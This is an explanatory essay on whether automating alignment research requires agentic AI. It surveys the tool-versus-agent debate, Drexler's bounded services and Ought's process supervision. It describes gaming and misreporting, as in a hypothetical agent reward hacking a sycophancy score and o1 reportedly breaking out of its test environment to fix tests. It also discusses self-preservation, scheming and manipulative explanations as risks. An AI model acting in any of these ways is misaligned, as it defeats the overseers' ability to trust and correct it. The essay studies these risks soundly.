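# Whether automating alignment research requires agentic AI colleagues

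## What alignment research involves and what makes an AI system an agent

Alignment research is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and with checking whether they do. Much of it resembles other experimental work on machine learning. Researchers train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT), test how they behave in unusual situations, examine their internal workings to find the causes of that behavior, and argue about what future systems might do. The field is young and short of experts, while AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their development work. Many plans for advanced AI therefore give part of the safety work to an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research with little human direction.

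People who accept this still disagree about what sort of system should do the work. One camp wants an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about a goal. Research is seldom a list of answerable questions. When a result looks odd, somebody has to notice, work out whether it is a bug or a discovery, and change the plan. A system that only answers when asked leaves all of that to people, who are in short supply. Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that if AI speeds up the building of more capable systems while safety work depends on slow, scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time. His target is AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This leaves the design of the system open, but the tasks include choosing what to do next, which is a reason to want a system with initiative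 and persistence.

The other camp would rather build a non-agentic predictor, which returns probabilities or answers but is not trained to use them to bring about any outcome. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that generating hypotheses and designing good experiments does not require human-like agency, and that using agents to build still smarter AI is particularly dangerous. Part of the worry is that giving alignment research to an advanced agent is circular. It requires knowing the agent's goals at the start, and the research exists because nobody can yet be sure what they are. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a programme in which each generation of agents helps to align the next and takes over a growing share of the research. This programme requires a first agent that is not scheming, meaning that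 it does not hide its own aims behind good behaviour. A predictor would avoid that requirement, provided it really has no aims.

### The stages of a project

An alignment research project usually has eight stages. Researchers choose a question, read the literature, propose a hypothesis, design an experiment, write the code, run it, interpret the results and decide what to do next. Surveys of AI-assisted research divide the work differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven steps for machine learning, including one for acquiring data and one for the final report, while *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) combines coding, running and interpreting into a single stage. Separating these three is useful because a system can write flawless code for an experiment and still misread the result. Researchers also return to earlier stages, such as when a puzzling result leads them to reread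 the literature or find a bug in the code.

AI has moved into some stages of alignment research much faster than others. In the March 2026 memo *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified execution, such as implementing a published method or running a standard test on a new model, within six to twelve months. Africa saw the bottleneck as turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which directions matter, and expected no AI substitute for that judgement within eighteen months. This is one researcher's forecast and relies partly on second-hand reports from AI companies, but it was consistent with practice in early 2026. According to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, assessed the agents inside four leading AI companies and saw no sign that any of the companies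 let an agent set the research agenda or divide the budget.

### Research taste

Researchers call the missing judgement research taste, the ability to tell which questions and ideas are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to choices about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Researchers also use taste mid-project to decide whether an anomaly deserves another week or whether to drop the whole idea.

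Taste is hard to measure because experts disagree about it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, Baig and colleagues kept only 92 comparisons in which one researcher felt strongly and saw a wide gap in quality. They estimate that experts agree on these 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60%, and the other models did no better than chance within the margin of error. The benchmark therefore covers only cases where a researcher has a firm view, and these may be easier to judge.

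Under this definition, a system can show taste without being an agent. For example, someone can give it five proposed experiments, ask which to run first, and get a single answer. Kanke's study allows a comparison of the two arrangements. Six models worked as agents on seven recent papers about language processing. They read each paper and its code, searched the literature, proposed five small experiments, and estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold they had set in advance. A fresh instance of the same model, given only the paper and the five written descriptions, made the same forecasts. Kanke scored both by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better). The agents scored 0.006 better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse, so the extra reading and searching produced no measurable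 gain in accuracy. The design may partly explain this, because each description had to be complete enough for a separate system to carry out the experiment and may have included most of what the agent had learned.

### Empirical, formal and conceptual work

How much taste a project needs depends partly on how easily someone can check the outcome. When trials take few resources and the score is clear, trying everything can partly replace good judgement.

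Researchers can check empirical work with experiments. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the training. Formal work, such as proving a new property of a debate protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, can be checked by reading the proof line by line. A competent reader can do this whoever wrote the proof. Conceptual work has no experiment or proof to check it when somebody must rely on it, so people have to judge it by thinking and arguing, which is why Carlsmith is most worried about automating this kind of work. He counts as conceptual the analysis by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) of the risk that training might produce a model which itself searches for ways to meet an objective,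 possibly a different objective from the one its developers had in mind.

The borders between these categories move as models improve, and experimenters can now test some of the early conjectures about deceptive AI. Carlsmith treats formal methods as a way of checking research, so he lists attempts to formalise agency under conceptual work. That seems right, since a reader can verify the theorems and still wonder whether the definition captures what people were worried about.

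### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

Bengio and colleagues describe agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals, and they treat agency as a matter of degree along three components.

*Affordances* are the actions available to a system, which determine the changes it can make in the world. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Internet access gives a system many more. Even a model on an isolated computer has some, because people read its output and act on it.

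*Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, other things being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with a classifier, a program that assigns probabilities to categories. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. Standard training scores the classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so it gets the best expected score by assigning one half to each. If the developer doubles the weight on cats, the best probability for "cat" becomes two thirds. The output now depends on the weighting as well as the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues count the added weighting as a preference. A language model that has only learned to predict human text resembles the unweighted classifier. Companies usually then train the model further by rewarding answers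 that people rate highly, which typically makes it goal-directed.

*Intelligence* covers acquiring knowledge, remembering it and reasoning with it.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three of intelligence, affordances and goals to pose the danger of humans losing control of it, so eliminating any one would be enough to "mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". Their argument is conceptual, and they don't claim that this would prevent loss of control entirely. A system without intelligence couldn't do useful research, and one with no affordances couldn't communicate its answers, so goals are the natural candidate for removal. Their proposed system, a predictor called Scientist AI, has no goals and, as a second precaution, limited affordances.

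They also point out how a user could undo this. The user asks the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, has a scaffold carry out the answer, feeds the new observations back in, and repeats. (A scaffold is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly, passes results between calls and may carry out actions.) The whole system then behaves as an agent even if the model inside it has no goals.

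### Tools, long horizons and goals of one's own

The word "agentic" often runs together three properties that a system can have separately.

A model that runs a web search or a calculation before it replies is using tools, but its job still ends with the reply. Tools expand what a system can do, slightly in the case of a search engine and enormously in the case of a command line with internet access.

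A system may also work over a long horizon, which means it must keep working towards one result throughout a long task. It can do this across separate sessions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude agents work on a problem for up to 48 hours, but every iteration starts a fresh session and continues from a memory file. A system can also run for a long time without making many choices. For example, a program can spend days putting ten thousand questions to a model in an order that a person fixed in advance. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) describes an AI system that studies language by querying large text collections, and says this system differs from such a pipeline because it works in a loop. The system forms a hypothesis, runs a query, interprets the result, and may use that result to shape the next query.

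A system can have goals of its own without having tools or a long planning horizon. An agent told to lower a model's error rate pursues an assigned goal. The fear is that it also favours some outcome nobody assigned, and keeps favouring it across tasks. Bengio and colleagues' main example is self-preservation, which they expect to emerge because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. Even a chatbot that answers one question at a time may slant its answers towards whatever earns approval, and in that respect it is further from a pure predictor than the weekend pipeline is. Tools and time do affect how much harm an unwanted goal can do, so Bengio and colleagues list narrower actions and shorter planning horizons among the ways to reduce risk.

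### One project done both ways

Language models sometimes agree with a user's false belief, which is called sycophancy. A small research project might test two explanations for this. Human raters may have rewarded agreement during training, so that the model endorses claims it would reject if asked neutrally. Or the model may treat the user's statement as evidence that the claim is true. A researcher could take several hundred factual questions that the model answers correctly and add a false belief to each, attributing it to the user in half the cases and to a third person in the other half. The model should agree with the false belief about equally often in both halves if it treats the statement as evidence, but more often when the belief is the user's if it is seeking approval.

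Both arrangements in the table use the same underlying model. The question-answering system has no tools and no memory between questions. The agent has a computer, a search engine, a budget and the instruction to find the cause.

| Stage | Question-answering system | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Ranks questions that the researcher has listed | Tries out sample conversations, finds that the model gives way most on medical claims, and proposes to study those |
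| Reading the literature | Summarises the papers it receives | Searches, follows citations and decides when to stop |
| Proposing a hypothesis | Lists explanations with a probability for each | Does the same, then drops one after a quick trial |
| Designing an experiment | Writes a full plan on request | Writes a plan and revises it when a pilot shows that the questions are too easy |
| Writing code | Writes it; the researcher pastes back the error messages | Writes, tests and repairs it |
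| Running it | Has no part; the researcher starts the run | Starts the run, watches it and restarts what fails |
| Interpreting results | Assesses the figures that the researcher supplies | Chooses which figures and transcripts to open |
| Deciding what to do next | Recommends a step when asked | Takes the step, or stops and reports |

Question answering can contribute to more of an alignment research project than one might expect. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) contains a prompt that gives a model an alignment proposal and asks for a 1,000-word plan of the best first experiment, detailed enough for someone to implement without further design decisions. A predictor can also help choose between ideas. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained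 small models to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark, and reached 77.1% accuracy. A model without this training scored 20.1%, well below chance, so some of the gain may come from learning to give a usable answer at all.

The arrangements differ more once results come in. Suppose that in many of the transcripts the model writes "you may be right" and then states the correct fact, and the scoring code counts those replies as agreement. The totals show the model going along with the false belief on 30% of the questions when the belief is the user's and on 12% when it is a third person's. The totals alone suggest that the model is seeking the user's approval. An agent that opens the transcripts can catch the scoring error without being asked. The question-answering system can also catch it if the researcher pastes in transcripts along with the totals, but a researcher who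 does that probably already suspects a problem.

If the agent's instructions also include a reward for lowering the rate of agreement, it may use its freedom at the next step to train the model to contradict users whether they are right or wrong. That would be reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that does not achieve what the score was meant to measure. The question-answering system could recommend the same training, but a person would have to read the recommendation and carry it out. A laboratory in a hurry might replace that person with a scaffold that executes each recommendation, returns the output to the model and prompts it for the next step. The laboratory would then be running an agent, even though the model had not changed.

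## The older dispute over tool AI, agent AI and AI services

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be an agent. It expected this agent to be far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way and to maximise a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. The institute's researchers therefore wanted to work out in advance a "Friendly" function that matched what humans want. Karnofsky (2012) objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that they had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool.

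### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defined tool AI and agent AI by their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it to a user, along with its likely effects and other actions that score well. His main example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

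Karnofsky thought a tool could do alignment research. He suggested that an AGI in tool mode might help so much with the Friendliness problem that earlier work on it would no longer matter, and that people could test a proposed utility function by experiment before giving it to an agent.

Tool AI's reliance on a fixed set of data is its weak point for research, since much of an empirical project consists of collecting new data. Karnofsky suggested that a tool could have a few safe, simple actions for fetching data, and otherwise explain what it would collect and why. People could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once those proved reliable. In the sycophancy project, a researcher might first let the tool open transcripts by itself, then run small pilots, and then full experiments. Each step is sensible, but by the end the tool is doing most of what the agent did.

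Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. One of his main objections concerns how the tool reports its plan. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so something has to select what the user sees. If the program selects explanations by predicting what the user will believe or do, it is choosing actions for their effect on a person, which a tool was supposed to avoid. Yudkowsky gives an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

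Yudkowsky also doubted that a tool for hard problems would have simple internal workings. Computer scientists needed about thirty years to show how to solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves. He argued that a program able to beat such results on request would have to do original research and write its own code before it answered.

In the comments, the two men argued over AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Karnofsky proposed computing AIXI's best policy, printing it in readable form and letting people question it before anyone carried it out. Yudkowsky answered that there was nothing readable to print, because AIXI predicts its sensory input by combining a huge range of programs, and nobody knows what those programs represent. He added that even describing a plan's effects requires knowing which effects people care about, because a complete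 list would never end. Karnofsky replied that software developers routinely overcome such problems with good interfaces.

Language models have given each side of this argument some support. They can describe a plan in ordinary words, so a researcher can usually read a proposed experiment. But companies train them on human ratings, which rewards them for how an explanation affects the reader. This matters most for conceptual research, where a persuasive wrong argument can look much like a right one.

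A tool's honest advice may also be to use an agent. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) points out that the AI is one of the user's resources, and often a uniquely effective one. If a researcher asks for the fastest way to explain a strange result, a tool with no desire for power could correctly recommend that the researcher let it run the experiments.

### Gwern's two arguments for agents

The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents even if they are safer. The first argument is economic:

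1. Users want outcomes, and advice is only a substitute. A driver wants to be at the destination, so a self-driving car is better than good directions.
2. A person who must approve each action slows the process down.
3. As the AI improves, the person's share of the total time grows and their contribution shrinks, until they cause more errors than they catch.
4. Competitors who remove the person therefore win, even if their AI is somewhat worse in other respects.

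The second step relies on Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup of a process when only part of it becomes faster. If people take up a share *h* of the time in each cycle and machines become *s* times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). The speedup can never exceed 1/*h*, however fast the machines become.

In research, the strength of this argument depends on how long experiments take. Suppose a person needs an hour to read a result and choose the next experiment. If each experiment takes 20 minutes, the person's hour is three quarters of the cycle, and an AI that decided instantly would make the cycle four times faster. If each experiment is a three-day training run, instant decisions would save less than 2% of the time. They would save more if the result arrived while the person was away, such as on a Friday night, or if a hundred runs finished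 at once.

For the third step, Gwern uses "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. Strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score success automatically, so everyone could see when human involvement had started to make play worse. Much alignment research has no such score, and a laboratory that removes people from that work may lose its only check on quality. Competition may still push it to do so, but the chess example is no reason to think the research would improve.

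The second argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. Gwern reasons that the methods that teach a system to act can also teach it how to learn. The system can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, which design to try and which experiment to run. Each choice can save effort or produce better information.

Active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label, shows how large the gain can be. On a simple problem, it reduces the number of labels needed to reach an error rate ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For example, a program might need to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". Locating that point to within a thousandth of the line takes about a thousand labels if the examples are random, but about ten if the program always chooses the middle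 of the remaining interval. Gwern also cites the Go program AlphaGo, which learned to play at a professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

Gwern also gives a proof, which the essay calls trivial, that the best agent can always do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except communicate. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. It also compares the best possible systems, so it doesn't show whether the agent that a laboratory actually trains will stop when it should.

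The argument from intelligence applies well to research, because choosing what to observe next is much of what researchers do. But its examples require very different amounts of agency. Attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input, is standard in language models and involves no plan for the outside world. A program that picks the next example to label needs a rule for valuing information, and it can stop after each choice. A predictor can rank experiments in a similar way. The argument does establish that a system restricted to old data is at a disadvantage, but it gives much less support to the claim that the system choosing the new data must have goals about what happens afterwards.

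### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that AI will automate AI research but denies that one agent has to do it. Research and development consists of tasks that developers can automate with many specialised systems. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes each of these systems as a service that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Some services can develop new ones, so the technology as a whole can improve itself without any single system rewriting its own code. In Drexler's model, this process can produce agents, but progress does not depend on them.

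Drexler also answers Yudkowsky's worry about explanations by distinguishing advice optimised for its results from advice optimised to make people accept it. A planner can score each plan by what would happen if the client followed it. It would have an incentive to manipulate the client only if its score depended on what the client did after reading the advice. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages. Training on human ratings comes close to scoring advice by the client's response, so a laboratory would have to keep such training out of the planning service.

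Drexler and Gwern disagree most directly about which decisions people will keep making. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that they can guide and monitor basic research from outside its central loop. Amdahl's law partly supports him. A researcher might choose a new question once a month but look at code and results many times a day, so leaving the monthly choice to a person would barely slow the research.

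Errors that pass from one service to another are a harder problem. Suppose a scoring service counts "you may be right" as agreement, as in the sycophancy example, and passes a tidy table of totals to an analysis service. Each service has completed its task, but somebody still has to suspect that the table is wrong. That is hard to define as a bounded task because nobody knows beforehand where the fault will be. Drexler expects AI criticism and monitoring to strengthen human oversight, and a service that inspected samples of raw transcripts would probably catch this error. But deciding how long to pursue an odd result would still take research taste.

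Drexler warns that AI services could make it easier to build dangerous agents. He also says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need further study.

### Soares on long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, connects agency to the length of the task. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition leaves open what happens inside the system. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

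Soares argues that long tasks in the real world involve surprises, and that a system that drifts to a new target after each surprise will not finish them. A system that does finish them must keep returning to some target, which is wanting in the behaviourist sense. He considers this almost a tautology. He then claims, admitting that he offers even less argument for it, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. An AI with the wrong target would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

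Commenters objected that this conflates two meanings of "want". If someone asks a language model how to achieve a goal and it keeps finding ways around obstacles, the system wants that goal by Soares's definition, but the user can change what it wants by changing the request. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on a stronger kind of want, one that people cannot control or detect. Defenders of the post answered that a controllable want is still a want, and that control is a separate question. That seems a fair reading of the first claim, but it means the case for danger depends almost entirely on the second.

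The defenders' better argument is about plans, and it applies directly to research. Nobody can write out a research programme in advance with a branch for every possible result, because there are too many branches and some results require new concepts. A question-answering system could therefore supply a full plan only if the plan included a reasoner that interprets results as they arrive. Otherwise people must keep giving the system observations and asking for the next step, and its trustworthiness matters as much as an agent's would. This is a strong case against planning a whole project with one question, but it does not show that a system asked for one step at a time must have the final result as its goal.

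A critical review posted under Soares's essay lists three ways to avoid the danger. An AI's desire to act with integrity might override its other aims. Developers might design its aims so that they do not lead to betrayal in new situations. Or people could choose not to build systems that pursue long tasks autonomously.

The evidence supports Soares's first claim better than his second. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes small tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and scores on three other tests correlated above 0.8. This fits the idea that recovering from surprises is part of doing long tasks, though a generally stronger model would probably do better on both the small tests and SWE-bench. *Aren't AIs just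 tools?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model removed an obstacle without being told how, but it was pursuing an assigned task, so the case is not evidence that the model had a goal of its own.

### When a scaffold does the planning

A scaffold could carry out a model's recommendations, store the question and the results, and query a fresh copy of the model for each step, so that each copy gives only one answer. Some of the arguments apply unchanged to this arrangement because they concern the whole system.

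| Argument | What it depends on | With a scaffold in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: a tool is safer because people review its options | Tools, and the absence of goals | Fails for the whole system unless people still approve the steps |
| Yudkowsky: choosing an explanation can mean steering the reader | Goals | Holds wherever people rely on the model's explanations |
| Gwern: agents win by acting faster | Tools | Holds, since the scaffold replaces the person |
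| Gwern: agents learn more by choosing their data | Tools, and a horizon long enough to repay exploration | Mostly holds, though an unchanged model learns only through the stored notes |
| Drexler: bounded services can automate research | Horizon | Holds for each call to the model; the scaffold needs limits of its own |
| Soares: success on long tasks goes with wanting | Horizon | Holds for the whole system, but not necessarily for the model |
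| Soares: the want may differ from the assigned goal | Goals | Weaker, because people can read and edit the goal in the scaffold |

How much weaker depends on where the planning happens. Ordinary code cannot determine that an odd result means the question was wrong. It can only pass the result to the model and prompt it for what to do, so the planning that takes judgement stays in the model. Even so, the model may aim only at a good next step. The Claude agents that restart from a memory file, for example, rely partly on something outside the model to stay on course.

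Training could undo this separation. One commenter on Soares's essay imagined preparing an AI for six-month projects by having a person rate each hour of its work. A model trained this way might learn only to take steps that look good to the rater, and so be less likely to pursue the final outcome. It might also be worse at research, because raters can undervalue an experiment whose benefit appears weeks later. A laboratory could instead reward the model when whole projects succeed. That would be slow and expensive, and it would favour a model that pursues the outcome, with a goal that nobody could change by editing the scaffold.

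## Ought's research assistants and the supervision of reasoning steps

A laboratory can train and check a model on individual steps instead of rewarding it for the success of whole projects. Ought, a non-profit that worked on AI alignment, spent several years on this idea. Its method was factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Someone working on one task doesn't need to know about the others or the purpose of the whole. If research divides up this way, no single part of the system needs a long horizon, and people can inspect each part.

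### Judging the process or the outcome

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, places machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole for a final result. For a process-based system, they divide the task in a way that humans understand, then supervise the reasoning steps directly, which is called process-based supervision. One example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which astronomers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

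A system can have separate parts and still not be process-based. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, has one network that represents the position, another that predicts the next position and a third that predicts the position's value and the best moves. Training adjusts all three together to win games, so the network that predicts the next position need not produce anything a person would recognise. If a laboratory trained a research scaffold's hypothesis and analysis modules on the final score, the hypothesis module could also produce output that a person wouldn't recognise.

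One reason Stuhlmüller and Byun give for preferring to supervise the process is that it works where nobody can observe outcomes in time. Their examples include alignment research, government policy and forecasts over several decades. Feedback is much faster for persuading people in short conversations or keeping them watching videos, so outcome-based training will tend to improve those skills first. A laboratory has to reward alignment research before it knows whether the future system built on it is safe, but it can already judge whether an argument follows or an experiment has a control group.

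The other reason is that outcome measures encourage reward hacking. A capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. In the sycophancy project, process-based supervision would remove the agent's reward for training the model to contradict everybody, because a reviewer would have to approve the training plan and could easily reject that one. The agent would still have an incentive to write plans that look good to the reviewer even if they aren't.

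Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training the whole system end to end can almost always do better on any one metric. Researchers in computer vision and language processing started with more structured systems and later abandoned them. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that advanced process-based systems might stay process-based, because a component that evaluates proposed changes would reject any that blurred the roles of the parts. A commenter asked why the people running the system would install such a rule when they were under pressure to improve the final metric. The commenter thought a more likely reason for modular systems to survive was that one generic module can serve many applications and so costs less to train.

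### Programming in relay

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which Ought divided cognitive work among people. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes on a problem, then left notes and code for a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. A single player would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

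Players spent much of their time catching up. One recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and in a few cases spending the full ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and players could not understand either in ten minutes.

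This is weak evidence against factored cognition. The players were inexperienced and spread across so many problems that only 25 had a chain of more than five people, and the experiment had no proper comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber said there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question. The relay was also an odd form of decomposition, since each player took over the whole problem and had to find a manageable piece of it. In later experiments, Ought used software that split a task into a tree of subtasks and showed each person only one of them.

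A language model might do better in a relay because it can read ten pages in seconds. Claude agents that begin each session from a memory file already work similarly, but they face the same difficulty when the notes leave out something important.

### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

A second experiment divided the checking of an argument among several judges. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used film reviews by the newspaper critic Roger Ebert in place of research papers. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built a case for it from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted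 a claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw a bare claim with no argument did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the results for 49 claims were as follows:

| | Method accepted the claim | Method rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim was true | 10 | 14 |
| Claim was false | 1 | 24 |

The method judged 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. It almost never accepted a false claim, which was the error Ought most wanted to avoid, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. These figures overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data. With another plausible setting, accuracy fell to 59% and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges gave widely different estimates for the same step, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined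 them.

The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", but the critic meant that these adults were immature. Other parts of the review made their age clear, but no short quotation did. In other cases, the judges failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. The second expert often could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations.

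Research has many errors of this kind. An experiment may lack a control condition, or a paper may never test the obvious alternative explanation. Each step can look fine to someone who sees only that step. Ought proposed letting critics write their own objections and making the steps simpler, but had not tried either when it published the results. The problem is probably worse for an overall safety assessment, where the flaw may be a danger that no step mentions.

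### How errors accumulate

Suppose a piece of research takes *n* steps, each of which depends on the one before and is right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them later, the whole chain is right with probability *p*ⁿ. A chain of twenty steps is right only 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable. For a twenty-step chain to be 95% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

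This is a good argument for checking steps. A reviewer who catches and fixes four out of every five errors raises the reliability of a step from 95% to 99%, which more than doubles the chance that the chain succeeds. But a reviewer can also wrongly reject good steps, and this may be part of what happened with the film reviews. The arguments there averaged about four steps. If judges pass a sound step 80% of the time, a sound four-step argument gets through only 41% of the time.

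Real projects can turn out better or worse than the formula predicts. Researchers often discover an early mistake because a later result makes no sense, and go back to fix it. A worker who sees only one step has little chance to do this. On the other hand, a project can get all twenty steps right and still answer the wrong question.

### Elicit

Ought's main product was Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that literature reviews suited a process-based system because people trust a review for the way its authors carried it out. Their post sketches how someone might find out whether iron supplements would help them:

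1. Clarify the question, including the kind of supplement and the benefit the person hopes for.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question, whether its participants resemble the person, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Discard the studies that fail any of these tests.
5. Summarise what remains, or relax the question and search again if nothing does.

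Elicit did a simpler version of this in 2022. A user typed in a question, and the program searched a database of papers, ranked them, and wrote a one-sentence answer from each abstract. It could also fill in a table with details such as the number of participants. The user chose which papers to trust and drew the conclusion. The program covered only the literature review, one of the eight stages of a research project, and it needed very little agency. For example, it never had to identify a bad question.

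Reppert and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, described how Ought improved programs of this sort. A developer runs the program, looks through a record of every call to the language model, and finds the step that went wrong. The developer then fixes that step, perhaps by dividing it further, giving the model more context or having it reason before it answers. They tried this on three tasks and compared the results with programs that divided the work less:

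| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo used in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assessing whether participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

The large gains show that decomposition can improve a model's performance as well as make its work easier to check. But people did the hard part of finding the faulty step and thinking of a remedy. The tasks also consist of extracting information from existing papers. A developer can work out a good procedure for finding the placebo because the same question comes up in thousands of trials. Much of alignment research involves searching for procedures that nobody has yet, and Claude agents working on an alignment problem in 2026 did worse when researchers gave them a fixed workflow.

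Elicit became an independent company in 2023, run by Stuhlmüller and Byun. By 2025, it offered a tool for systematic reviews, which try to collect and assess all the studies on a question. The tool searched for papers, screened them against criteria and extracted the data. Users could edit the criteria and overrule individual decisions. The tool carried out more steps than Elicit had in 2022, but people had still fixed the order and purpose of those steps.

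### Which tasks could a model take over?

In April 2022, Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered between $200 and $2,000 for each good example of a task that an AI system might do for an alignment researcher. The prize aimed to make an old disagreement concrete. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers, thought that early AI systems could contribute a lot to alignment research. Yudkowsky thought that any system able to do the important parts would already be dangerous, and compared asking for a safe one to asking for water that isn't wet.

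The announcement works through two examples. In one, a researcher asks questions about a paper, such as why its authors penalised a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. In the other, the researcher wants new ideas for getting a model to report what it knows about events that humans can't see, and then asks how each idea could fail. A longer list of candidates includes:

- turning a high-level goal into a research plan, and carrying out the first step of a given plan
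- finding ways in which a plan could fail, or a described system could be misaligned
- listing the arguments and evidence for and against a claim, and reconciling evidence that conflicts
- reviewing what the literature says about a question
- asking a question that helps a researcher to develop an idea.

Ought expected the models of 2022 to do poorly if given these tasks directly, and thought they would be more useful inside workflows that divided the tasks further. It also preferred tasks that help alignment research more than they help AI development in general. It therefore considered checking philosophical reasoning about human values a better candidate than turning rough proposals into code, which would speed up both kinds of work.

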